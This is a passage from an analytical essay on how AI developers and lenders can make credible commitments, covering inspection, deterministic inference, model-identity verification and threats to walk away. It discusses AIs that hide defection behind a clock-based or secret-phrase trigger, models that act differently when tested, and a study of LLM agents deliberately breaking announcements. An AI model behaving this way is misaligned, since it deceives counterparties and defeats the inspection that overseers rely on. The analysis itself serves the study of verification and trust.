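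This difference matters more when the stakes are larger. If the loan and its profits were ten times as large, the developer would have to turn down $800,000 to keep a promise to cooperate, or $133,000 to keep a promise not to randomise. Skipping an inspection would still save the counterparty only $2,000, if a larger loan didn't need a more thorough inspection. But she might also save money by inspecting carelessly. Kovařík and colleagues point out that even a counterparty paid by the developer to inspect will be tempted to do less than her best and keep some of the money.

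### When weaker promises are worth having

Kovařík judges a tool such as inspection by how much it reduces the total cost of reaching a good outcome. By that test, inspection can be worthless even when it greatly reduces how strong a commitment has to be. Suppose the developer can buy the courier's $100 contract, which holds up to $100,000. The developer could then promise a fully cooperative AI, and the counterparty could lend without inspecting. Paying $2,000 for an inspection to allow a weaker promise would waste money, because the same contract covers both promises.

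Inspection helps if strong promises are expensive or impossible. A developer with a reputation worth $20,000 can credibly promise not to randomise, but it can't credibly promise to cooperate. Without inspection, a less generous promise wouldn't be credible either. Even if the developer promised an AI that cooperates only 84% of the time, it would gain $67,200 by sending one that always defects.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. If it became easy to make such commitments strong enough to cover the full $80,000, developers could promise cooperation directly, and the case for inspection would weaken.

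### Narrow, weak and unreliable promises

A commitment can be limited because it rules out few options, because the penalty for breaking it is small, or because it binds only some of the time. These limits have different effects.

A narrow promise may still be unbreakable. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) studies players who can give up actions one after another before they play, losing a tiny amount of payoff each time. In a pure coordination game, where both players want the same result, they can avoid every inefficient equilibrium if they can also commit to making no further commitments. The only subgame perfect equilibrium, where every threat and promise would be worth carrying out, then gives both players their best outcome. The loan game isn't a pure coordination game, since the developer would rather steal, but the promise not to randomise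 is narrow in the same way. The 13.3 is the penalty that would make the developer keep that promise, which is separate from how narrow the promise is.

Now suppose the promise not to randomise is unbreakable when it binds, but binds only with probability *ρ*. The developer finds out whether it is bound before it chooses an AI, and the counterparty doesn't. A free developer sends the 5/6 AI, which earns her nothing on average. A bound one usually sends an honest AI and sometimes one that always defects. As long as *ρ* is above 12%, there is an equilibrium with these average payoffs:

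Counterparty: 20*ρ* − 2.4

Developer: 33.3 − 13.3*ρ*

If the promise binds half the time, she averages $7,600 and the developer $26,700. A guaranteed penalty of $10,000 gave her nothing, but a penalty of $13,400 that applies half the time would be enough, even though it averages only $6,700. The developer's promise therefore depends on how often the penalty is large enough to stop the developer from randomising, not on the average penalty. The developer would prefer an unreliable promise to a reliable one, as long as the counterparty still found it worthwhile to deal.

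### Promises that rarely bind

Economists have studied unreliable promises mainly in bargaining over how to divide a gain. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who said in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions and labor issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts. Most observers had doubted that Greece would hold to its position, so Tatur asked what such an announcement could achieve.

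In his model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it. An attempt succeeds with a small probability, and the other side can see the attempt but not whether it worked. If the seller's price is above the buyer's, each player then insists or compromises, though a committed player has to insist. If both insist, there is no sale. If only one insists, that player's price applies, and if both compromise, they settle on a price in between.

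Tatur's Theorem 1 says that when the chances of being committed are small enough, an equilibrium exists, and in every equilibrium both players try to commit to slightly incompatible prices. They then compromise whenever they are free to. As both chances shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the prices converge to a generalised Nash bargaining solution. If the two sides haggle equally well, this is the price that maximises

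(buyer's gain)^*a* × (seller's gain)^*b*

where *a* : *b* is the ratio of the buyer's chance of being committed to the seller's. For example, suppose the lender and the developer had only to divide a safe profit of $40,000, and each cared only about the money. If her promises bound 2% of the time and the developer's 1%, she would get close to two-thirds, or $26,700. If only one side had any chance of being committed, that side could take everything (given a further assumption that rules out some unstable equilibria).

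In Theorem 2, a successful attempt to commit imposes a random penalty for backing down, which must sometimes be large enough to make the player insist whatever happens. Equilibria of the earlier kind still exist and lead to the same price, whatever the distribution of penalties. There may also be equilibria in which only one player tries to commit, but Tatur shows that even a negligible cost of haggling would remove them. He concludes that bargaining power depends more on how often a commitment has some force than on how large the penalty is. If large penalties are harder to arrange, people should therefore tend to use modest ones.

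That advice doesn't fully apply to the loan. Tatur's players can't cheat each other once they have agreed on a price, so commitment affects only how they share the gain. In the loan game, commitment has to make the deal possible. A penalty below $13,300 doesn't stop the developer from randomising, however reliably it applies.

### Costs that grow with the concession

The strength of a promise may also depend on what the other side asks for. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two people who divide a sum of money by announcing demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the total, each person can stick to their own demand or accept the other's offer. Accepting carries an extra penalty that rises with the amount conceded. For example, a politician who backs down may lose votes, a union official may lose their job, and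 others lose face. If both stick, they try again later, and the delay makes the money worth less to them.

In this model, the strength of a player's commitment depends partly on how much the opponent demands. If the opponent demands nearly everything, the player gains almost nothing by giving way and will stick to its commitment. The player may back down if the demand is smaller, because giving way then leaves it with more.

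Dutta gives exact results for players who know each other well, and who would therefore abandon any plan if both preferred another that they expected to follow in other circumstances. Such players agree at once. If they are equally patient and conceding a dollar costs each of them an extra dollar, each gets between a third and two-thirds of the sum. If conceding a dollar costs an extra $10, each gets between 47.6% and 52.4%. If it costs one player an extra $20 and the other $10, the first gets between 64.5% and 67.7%, so a player benefits from having a higher cost of backing down.

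As these costs become very steep, the range shrinks to a single division (Dutta's main theorem, Proposition 8). This division is a Kalai bargaining solution, which gives the two players as much as possible while keeping their payoffs in a fixed ratio. The ratio depends on how patient they are and on their relative costs of conceding small amounts. The players never incur the steepest costs in equilibrium, because they make compatible demands.

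Costs of this kind would be a poor way to hold the counterparty to her threshold. Suppose she promises to refuse any AI below 100%, and accepting one costs her $1,200 in lost reputation for each percentage point of shortfall. Accepting a 99% AI would cost her $1,200 and earn her $18,800. She would accept any AI above about 91.7%. A steeper cost would raise that figure, but never to 100%, because a small enough shortfall would still cost her very little. A flat penalty of $20,000 for any breach would hold the threshold at 100%.

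### What a theorem on least strength would state

Kovařík thought it would be straightforward to restate some of the results on inspection in terms of strength, so that they showed how much weaker commitments could be once inspection was available. He left the work to others. For simple trust games like the loan, the calculation above already gives such a result. Let *g* be what the counterparty gains from cooperation and *l* what she loses from defection. The highest risk of defection she will accept is then *g*/(*g* + *l*), and if inspection is cheap enough:

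Least strength of a promise not to randomise = *g*/(*g* + *l*) × (developer's gain from defecting)

Without inspection, a promise to cooperate has to be strong enough to outweigh the whole gain from defecting. The multiplier is always below one, so inspection reduces the strength needed. The reduction is smallest when the counterparty has much to gain and little to lose, because she will then tolerate an AI that defects often.

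Part of this extends to the generalised trust games covered by Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper. Each AI that randomises may earn the developer more if inspection reveals only its probabilities than if inspection reveals its exact action. A penalty as large as the biggest such difference, which the developer pays whenever an inspection uncovers a breach, is enough to preserve the good equilibrium. In the loan game, the 5/6 AI earns 33.3 under the weaker inspection and 16.7 under the exact one, which again gives a penalty of 16.7. In larger games a smaller penalty might also work, so a full theorem would have to find the minimum and prove that nothing below it works.

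In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) study three or more players who must all agree on how to divide a sum. Each player can promise to reject any offer below a threshold they choose, and each promise binds with probability *ρ*. They prove that an equilibrium without wasteful delay exists if and only if *ρ* is at least (1/2)^(1/(*n* − 2)), where *n* is the number of players. This is 50% for three players and about 92% for ten. With three players, a player who raises her threshold gains if the other responder's promise fails and loses the same amount if it holds, so she gains nothing on average if promises hold at least half the time.

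In their model, there is little delay when promises almost never bind, and delay at first increases as promises become more reliable, so stronger commitments aren't always better. An equilibrium with delay also exists at every level of reliability. A theorem for inspection games would therefore have to establish whether every strength above the minimum works, and whether the commitment removes the bad equilibrium or only adds a good one.

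It would also have to specify who pays for the commitment, and when. In *K-Implementation* (2011), an outside party promises payments that make the desired choice the only sensible one for the players, and the aim is to find the smallest amount it might have to pay. For the loan, that is $80,000, enough to make honesty as profitable for the developer as theft. The outside party would have to pay this every time the loan went well, whereas a penalty that works costs nobody anything. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) instead has the players pay deposits to a third party over a fixed number of rounds. The proof gives an explicit deposit and number of rounds sufficient to sustain cooperation, but the third party has to see what everyone does.

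Even with all of this specified, the minimum may be hard to compute. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) studies how to find the smallest deposits that make a desired behaviour an equilibrium. If every player can see all earlier moves, the problem is equivalent to linear programming, which can be solved efficiently. If some moves are hidden, as the developer's choice of AI is in the loan game, the paper conjectures that the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

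## Checking that an AI does not randomise

A penalty can hold a developer to its promise not to randomise only if somebody can tell when the developer has broken it. The models of inspection skip this problem, because they assume that the counterparty learns an AI's exact probabilities. With a real AI, she would have to establish that:

- the AI always takes the same action when it receives the same inputs;
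- the AI she inspects is the one that will handle her money;
- she can reproduce every input that affects the action.

Engineers have made a lot of progress since 2025 on making AI systems repeatable, and some on proving which system is running. Reproducing the inputs is much harder.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The draw normally uses pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same scores and seed will draw the same token. An operator can also switch the draw off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so the system always picks the token with the highest score.

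Even at temperature zero, a model's output often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

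The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The server would give the same results again if it received the same batch, but a user can't see how busy the server is, so the differences look random to her.

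An honest developer could therefore break its promise by accident. If, in eight cases out of 1,000, rounding made an AI steal the $100,000 loan instead of repaying it, the lender would lose $960 on average. A dishonest developer could deliberately build an AI close to the point where rounding changes its decision, then blame the server when it steals.

### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the researchers had improved one of the slowest parts. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon added a deterministic mode. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference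 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

Speed remained an obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down every other request in its batch and cut the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggested this may be why operators mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

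*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster deterministic method. The system processes each new prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size, so the fast, ordinary calculations always run in the same order. In one test with 32 requests, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds on a normal system, 88.4 with the earlier deterministic method and 32.6 with CoRun. The guarantee holds only if the hardware, software and configuration stay the same, so an inspector would need the same kind of machine as the developer.

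A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define an inference system as deterministic if, on a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce scores that are identical down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. With one small model, Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With another, Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category of test.

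One of those categories matters particularly to an inspector, who can quickly check a transcript by feeding the whole text to the model at once instead of generating it again token by token. On Gemma3-4B, the two methods gave identical scores in only 5 of 384 comparisons under one vLLM configuration. With Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, the scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved, with proof-checking software, that scheduling and memory management can't change Vosti's results and that its basic calculations come out the same in any batch. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

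A proof of this kind covers the program that runs the model, whatever the model's weights. The inspector can therefore know that the AI will do the same thing every time without understanding why it would repay a loan. This makes a promise not to randomise easier to check than a promise to send an honest AI, which somebody would have to check by studying each AI's behaviour.

The developer can leave the temperature above zero if it fixes a seed and gives it to the counterparty before she inspects the AI, because she can then reproduce every draw. Its promise still allows it to choose the seed at random in private, since this amounts to choosing among AIs that don't randomise. However, the counterparty could also use the seed to work out any password the AI generates from it.

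### Whether the inspected AI is the one that acts

A deterministic system can still run the wrong model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) checks for this by comparing a provider's output with what a trusted copy of the model would generate from the same seed. If the provider is running the right model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and rounding explains most of the mismatches. Within 300 tokens, the method can almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version the provider has compressed to save money.

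This works well for detecting a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout. But with a loan, a single token in a payment instruction might decide whether the lender gets her money back. Karvonen and colleagues note that one token usually provides too little evidence for a reliable verdict, since an honest provider also produces occasional mismatches. If inference were fully deterministic, an inspector with the same model, software and hardware could rerun the AI and treat a single mismatch as proof that something had changed.

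Most such methods need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, identifies only one method that customers can use without that help to check a model's identity. It compares samples from the service with samples from a reference copy, and its median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. If the model's weights are secret, customers have no reference copy and can only find out whether the service has changed since they last sampled it. Needing the provider's help may be less of a problem in the loan game, where the developer earns nothing unless it can convince the lender.

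A developer can help others check its AI without revealing the model. In cryptography, a commitment is a short string of data that fixes a secret without disclosing it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes using such commitments for a model's parameters and intermediate results, so that a customer can check a remote run with a few proofs and without re-running the whole model.

In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule. It then proves that the committed model could have generated each response, and the customer can verify the proof on an ordinary computer. Earlier methods that proved every step were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Song's system checks a random sample of the steps instead, and took about 450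 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Checking only a sample of the steps leaves a gap that matters for the loan. At Song's default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes the proofs take 6.6 times as much work, and catching one altered token in a long answer would require checking nearly all of it. The provider also contributes a number to each request, and Song's guarantee does not cover a provider that tries different numbers until the sampling gives a result it likes. A counterparty who wants to rule out randomness would have to make the provider fix that number in advance.

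### Attested chips and published code

Some chips can report what software they are running through a process called attestation, in which the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. Suppose an auditor has examined a program and found that it contains a particular model, a fixed seed and no connection to a source of random numbers. The counterparty could then check that the fingerprint from the developer's server matches that of the audited program. The developer would have to show its model to the auditor but not to the counterparty.

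Song objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker. The counterparty has to rely on the maker's keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The method also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Still, a lender may have good reason to trust a chip maker with no stake in her loan over a developer that could gain $100,000 from it.

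Publishing the AI's complete code would let anyone search it for a source of randomness. If the developer shares only a portion, as Bobble does in the 2023 example from Kovařík and colleagues, the rest could contain a random number generator. Published code doesn't show what is running on the developer's server, so the counterparty would also need attestation or would have to run the AI on a computer she controls.

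### Details that the inspector can't foresee

The hardest objection is that an AI can be unpredictable without randomising. Suppose the developer's AI steals the money if the transfer arrives when the seconds on the clock are a multiple of six, and repays it otherwise. Ten of the 60 seconds in each minute are multiples of six, so the AI cooperates 5/6 of the time. It uses no randomness, so it would pass every test of determinism. But the lender doesn't know in which second the bank will complete the transfer, so she can predict the AI's choice no better than if it rolled a die.

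We can write the AI's action as *f*(*x*, *z*), where *x* is the inputs that the inspector can reproduce and *z* is everything else that affects the action. If the action changes with *z*, she can at most learn how often the AI will cooperate across the values of *z* that might occur. The developer could use *z* to lower the cooperation rate to 5/6, and the deal would unravel as it did without the promise. An input that the developer controls is worse still, because the developer can choose it after the inspection. For example, if the AI steals whenever it receives a secret phrase, the developer can wait until the inspection is over to decide whether to send the phrase.

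The inspector might find the rule about the clock by reading the code of a short program, but in a neural network the rule could be spread over billions of weights that nobody can read in this way.

Kovařík argued in 2025 that this problem gets worse as AIs become more capable. Having an AI's code and weights may seem enough to predict what it will do. But a smarter agent, he argued, takes more features of its situation into account, and an accurate test has to match all the features that the agent attends to. At some point this becomes prohibitively difficult. Generating test cases at random wouldn't solve the problem either, because real situations contain details that a random process would almost never produce. (More generally, models may behave differently if they can tell that they are being tested.)

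The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a more capable AI can notice more details without letting them affect whether it repays a loan. A developer also has a reason to train its AI not to react to irrelevant details if such reactions lose it business. The inspector can look for these reactions by changing the date, the names or the wording and running the AI again. But she can vary only the details she thinks of, and a dishonest developer would have its AI react to one she is unlikely to think of.

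Another reply is to restrict the AI's inputs. The two sides could agree on a list of inputs and run the AI in a closed environment without a clock or internet connection. Song's system partly does this, because it commits the provider to its hidden instructions and fixes how each request reaches the model. But an AI that invests money needs current prices, and inspectors today cannot test it on next month's prices.

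The developer could separate the decision to repay from the investing. One AI would trade with full access to the news, and a small program would decide whether to repay the lender, using only the loan terms and the final balance. An inspector could test that program on every balance that matters. But she could also confirm that it always repays, so the developer might as well promise repayment directly. The promise not to randomise is therefore most useful when the AI's decision is too complicated for anyone to certify as honest but depends on few enough inputs for the inspector to reproduce it.

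Kovařík also mentioned that an AI could openly avoid probing its surroundings more than its task required. He expected an AI to do this only if it would gain from cooperating with the test, and warned that a powerful misaligned AI could pretend to do it.

If some unpredictability remains, the counterparty can estimate the AI's cooperation rate from repeated tests under varied conditions and compare it with her acceptance threshold. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that her tests match the conditions of the real loan.

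### Detecting a breach afterwards

A single theft can't show whether the developer kept its promise, and a longer record of loans helps less than the lender might expect. A developer keeps its promise if it sends a dishonest AI 2% of the time and an honest one otherwise, but breaks it if it always sends an AI that cooperates 98% of the time. In both cases, there would be about two thefts in 100 loans.

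If an auditor can run the developer's AI repeatedly under identical conditions, any difference in how it acts would reveal a breach. If the AI cooperates 5/6 of the time, ten runs have an 84% chance of including both a repayment and a theft. If it cooperates 99% of the time, ten runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing this, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance. The AI that acts on the clock would pass all these tests if the clock showed the same time in every run.

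Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if the other players or an outsider can detect a violation by observing the game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, they argue that courts and reputation can enforce such commitments, and that any external enforcement seems nearly impossible without this property. A promise not to steal is ex post verifiable because the lender can see whether her money is gone. But a promise about how the developer built its AI isn't, unless the developer also provides evidence about the AI's internals.

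The developer could provide that evidence by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its model and seed before the loan and keeping a complete log of the AI's inputs. After a theft, an auditor would open the commitment and run the AI again on the logged inputs. If the AI repaid the loan this time, the developer would have broken its promise. If it stole the money again, the developer would have kept its promise, and the lender would have no claim under it. This requires deterministic inference, because otherwise the developer could blame any difference on rounding.

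Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players can also make deliberate randomness verifiable by using a public source of random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss. In a simple version of the toss, each side picks a secret digit and publishes a commitment to it. Both then reveal their digits, and the last digit of the sum is the result. Neither side can control it, because each has to choose before seeing the other's digit.

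A developer could use this method to promise a cooperation rate of exactly 90%. After the lender had handed over the money, the two sides would draw a random digit, and the AI would be allowed to keep the money only if the digit was zero. The lender could then detect a violation from a single loan. The average payoffs would be the same as under a 10% cap on defections, so the developer would earn more than by promising not to randomise.

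Public randomness could therefore make the promise not to randomise unattractive to developers. But a promise to follow a public random digit, though easy to check, may still be hard to keep. Whenever the digit required the AI to repay, the developer would face the full temptation to steal, and a developer that couldn't credibly resist it would still need the weaker promise.

### What announcements are worth

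It would be much simpler if the counterparty could just ask the AI what it was going to do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down a plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, and collected about 126,000 observations.

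The agents broke their word much more often in some games than in others. The table shows each model's lowest and highest rates in groups where all five agents ran the same model.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
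| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so the agents have a strong common interest. In the Diner's Dilemma, they split a restaurant bill equally, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. The loan is more like the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2's and Claude's announcements were most reliable in the game where the agents had least reason to mislead one another, but Llama's results don't fit this pattern.

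In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements appeared deliberate, because the agent's private plan had already described the action it later took. Shi and colleagues caution that such plans may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Broken announcements didn't always hurt the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

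Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Repetition helped less when agents with different habits played together. Llama tended to act as if the others would do what they said. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

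Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed AI systems. They also tested what agents said about their own actions, whereas in the loan game the developer makes the promise and could be penalised for breaking it. But their results give a lender little reason to rely on an AI's announcement if nothing enforces it.

Companies that run AI models don't always deliver what they advertise, and sometimes they don't know it. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some companies' versions of the model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The fault was in the sampling, the step that a promise not to randomise would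 cover, and it went unnoticed for weeks.

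## Whether a threat to walk away will be believed

The counterparty's threat to refuse an AI is hardest to believe when she would have to carry it out. Suppose she has promised to refuse any AI that cooperates less than 100% of the time, pays $2,000 for an inspection, and finds that the AI cooperates 99% of the time. She can't get the fee back, and lending would earn her $18,800 on average, while walking away would earn her nothing. The developer also wants her to lend. If it expects her to give in, it will send her this kind of AI.

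Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out empty threats of this kind. In the good equilibrium with a threshold of 100%, no developer sends a 99% AI, so planning to refuse one doesn't make the counterparty worse off, and neither side gains by changing its strategy.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a particular decision point, and a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. One subgame of the loan begins after an inspection reveals a 99% AI. Only the counterparty still has a choice, and she does better by lending, so her plan to refuse fails the test. It fails in the same way for every AI above 5/6, and without the threat the deal unravels as before.

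Something therefore has to make refusal worth her while at that moment. Economists have studied several arrangements that might do this, and they all face the objection that people can renegotiate. Once the 99% AI is on the table, both sides would gain from the loan, so both have a reason to undo whatever stands in its way. (Neither paper on simulation works through these arrangements, so the figures for the loan below follow from its payoffs.)

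### A reputation for refusing

A lender who expects to make more loans has something to lose by giving in. Suppose that after each deal she has a probability *δ* of getting another, with a new developer. Suppose also that developers learn whether she has kept to her threshold, and that if she ever breaks it they expect her to do so again, which ends all lending. Her reputation then earns her $17,600 in each future deal, while giving in once earns her at most $20,000. She will refuse if

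17.6 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 20

where *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is the average number of deals still to come. This holds if *δ* is at least 53%.

A threshold of 90% would need a *δ* of about 58%. The lender would be tempted by at most $8,000, but each future deal would be worth only about $5,800 to her. A lower threshold is easier to keep with a fixed penalty but harder with reputation, because the future profits she would lose shrink faster than the temptation.

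Reputation works less well for an unusually large deal. If the chance of another deal is 90%, the lender's reputation is worth $158,400, but on a loan ten times the usual size, a 99% AI would earn her $188,000, so she would take it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 taxonomy of ways in which advanced AIs might bind themselves, similarly warns that if the stakes grow over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A commenter replied that the parties could use their early dealings to arrange for many small decisions instead of a few large ones. For example, a lender could pay out a large loan in instalments.

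Reputation also fails to make the threat believable if everyone knows which deal will be the last. The lender would accept a 99% AI in that deal, so she has no reputation to protect in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

The lender can renegotiate by quietly making an exception. Outsiders see only that she made a loan, and they can't tell a 99% AI from a 100% one unless she publishes her inspection reports. Even if the exception becomes public, the next developer gains nothing by shunning her, so it would rather overlook the lapse and make a deal. If every developer does that, she loses nothing by giving in.

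### Money that she would forfeit

The lender could instead sign a contract to pay $20,000 if she ever lends to an AI below her threshold. If she would owe the money to the developer, the contract is useless, because a developer with a 99% AI would waive the payment to get the loan.

If she would owe the money to a bank, she can negotiate with it. The bank gets nothing if she refuses the AI, so it would do better to accept $5,000 and cancel the contract. She would still make $13,800 on average. They can make the same kind of bargain for any AI above 5/6, since there is always some profit to share. A developer that foresees this will ignore the contract.

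Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found the same problem when an established firm signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor. Once the competitor has entered the market, the firm and its workers can change the contract if both benefit. If they have the same information, the contract doesn't deter anyone. If one knows something the other doesn't, the contract can still have some deterrent effect. In the loan example, a bank that didn't know how much the deal was worth to the lender might ask too much for releasing her, and the talks might fail.

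*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) compares two ways for a firm to commit itself. A firm can't easily undo a capital investment, but the parties to a contract can soon drop it if they all want to. The lender's penalty would be harder to undo if nobody stood to receive it. For example, she could put $20,000 under the control of a program that destroys the money if she breaks her promise. She would have nobody to bargain with, although she might still get round the program by lending through another company. The program would also need reliable evidence of what the inspection found.

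### Handing over the decision

A lender who doubts her own resolve can let someone else decide, such as a loan officer who loses his job if he approves an AI below the threshold. This works only if the developer knows the officer's real instructions, because the lender could show the developer a strict contract and privately tell the officer to be flexible.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether contracts that outsiders can't see can work as commitments. He argues that they can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the employer and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. If these conditions don't hold, hidden contracts can change the outcomes. A lender who wants a dependable effect should therefore make public the officer's contract and any later changes to it.

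*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an automatic device doesn't remove the intelligent agent who set it up. The lender could put the $100,000 in an account that a program releases only on receiving a report of a 100% AI. The program can't be flattered or bribed, but if the lender has another $100,000 elsewhere, she can lend that instead.

Automatic devices are also inflexible. The taxonomy gives the example of nuclear control systems, where unforeseen events such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. A loan program would do less harm, but it would turn away an honest developer whose AI had a 1% fault, however well the developer explained the fault. If the lender keeps the power to override the program in such cases, a dishonest developer will also claim to have a fault.

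### A rule from a regulator

A regulator could fine any lender $20,000 for accepting an AI below 100%. The lender and the developer can't waive the fine themselves, but they can ask the regulator for an exemption. An exemption would benefit both of them on that loan, but the case against it is that other developers would then send worse AIs. A regulator that oversees thousands of loans has more reason to care about this than a single lender does, though it may also face more pressure to grant exemptions.

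A public fine has the further advantage that developers know how large it is. A lender's private reasons for keeping her word may be strong, but developers can't see them. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a principal who promises to respond to an agent's action in a certain way and may later prefer to break the promise. Only the principal knows how strong the temptation is. Li proves that every principal then does only as well as one whom everybody knows to be the most tempted. (The proof uses the Intuitive Criterion, a standard restriction on what people may infer from an unexpected offer.)

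In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to put in, and the borrower then repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her assets. If investors know that her assets are worth 0.75, she can credibly offer 50% interest, and she earns 0.25. If they think her assets might be as low as 0.3125, she offers 25% and earns 0.1875, even if she actually has 0.75. Li concludes that only measures that improve the worst case are worth having. In another example, government agencies pay a statutory penalty if they cheat a supplier. A harsh penalty doesn't help an agency that suppliers can't tell apart from agencies with mild penalties.

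Li's result fits a developer's promise to repay better than a lender's threat to refuse. Li's principals hurt the other side when they break their word, whereas a lender who gives in helps the developer. The worst case matters less in the loan game. Suppose that half of all lenders would refuse an AI that cooperates less than 100% of the time, the other half would give in, and developers can't tell them apart. Each lender inspects 80% of the time. An AI that cooperates 5/6 of the time is then refused in 40% of cases, so it earns the developer 60% of $33,300, or $20,000. The honest AI earns the same. If slightly more than half of lenders would refuse, developers do better to send the honest AI, and the lenders who would have given in also benefit. A rule that binds most lenders may therefore be enough.

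### When the counterparty is an AI

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is mainly about how advanced AIs could make commitments to one another, and contains little about commitments to humans. Some of the mechanisms it describes would be available only if the counterparty were also an AI.

The simplest way for AIs to check each other's threats to walk away is to read each other's code. According to the taxonomy, this is unlikely to work with current methods, which produce large, opaque systems. AIs might later redesign themselves to be easier to read, because transparency would win them more deals. But even an AI with readable code could undermine its commitment by changing something in its surroundings beforehand. For example, a lending AI might show the developer an honest promise to refuse 99% AIs after setting up another system that would accept them.

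Several AIs could also build a more capable arbitrator to judge whether each of them means what it promises. If they built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. It might have to be far more capable than the AIs it judged. According to the taxonomy, humans still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Running the arbitrator could also cost more than the extra deals are worth.

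A less demanding option is a network of trust, in which two AIs that can't read each other both trust a third. One might trust it because they share part of their design, and the other because they have a history together. This works only if such links already exist, and the taxonomy gives only a rough sketch of the idea.

The taxonomy also argues that threats may need different mechanisms from promises to cooperate. Checking that someone is committed often takes work from both sides, and the target of extortion has little reason to help. But when a lender threatens to refuse bad AIs, the developer should be willing to help her prove that she means it, because without the threat the loan falls through and the developer earns nothing.

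### The promise to inspect

The threshold protects the counterparty only if developers also believe she will inspect their AIs, even though skipping an inspection saves her $2,000.

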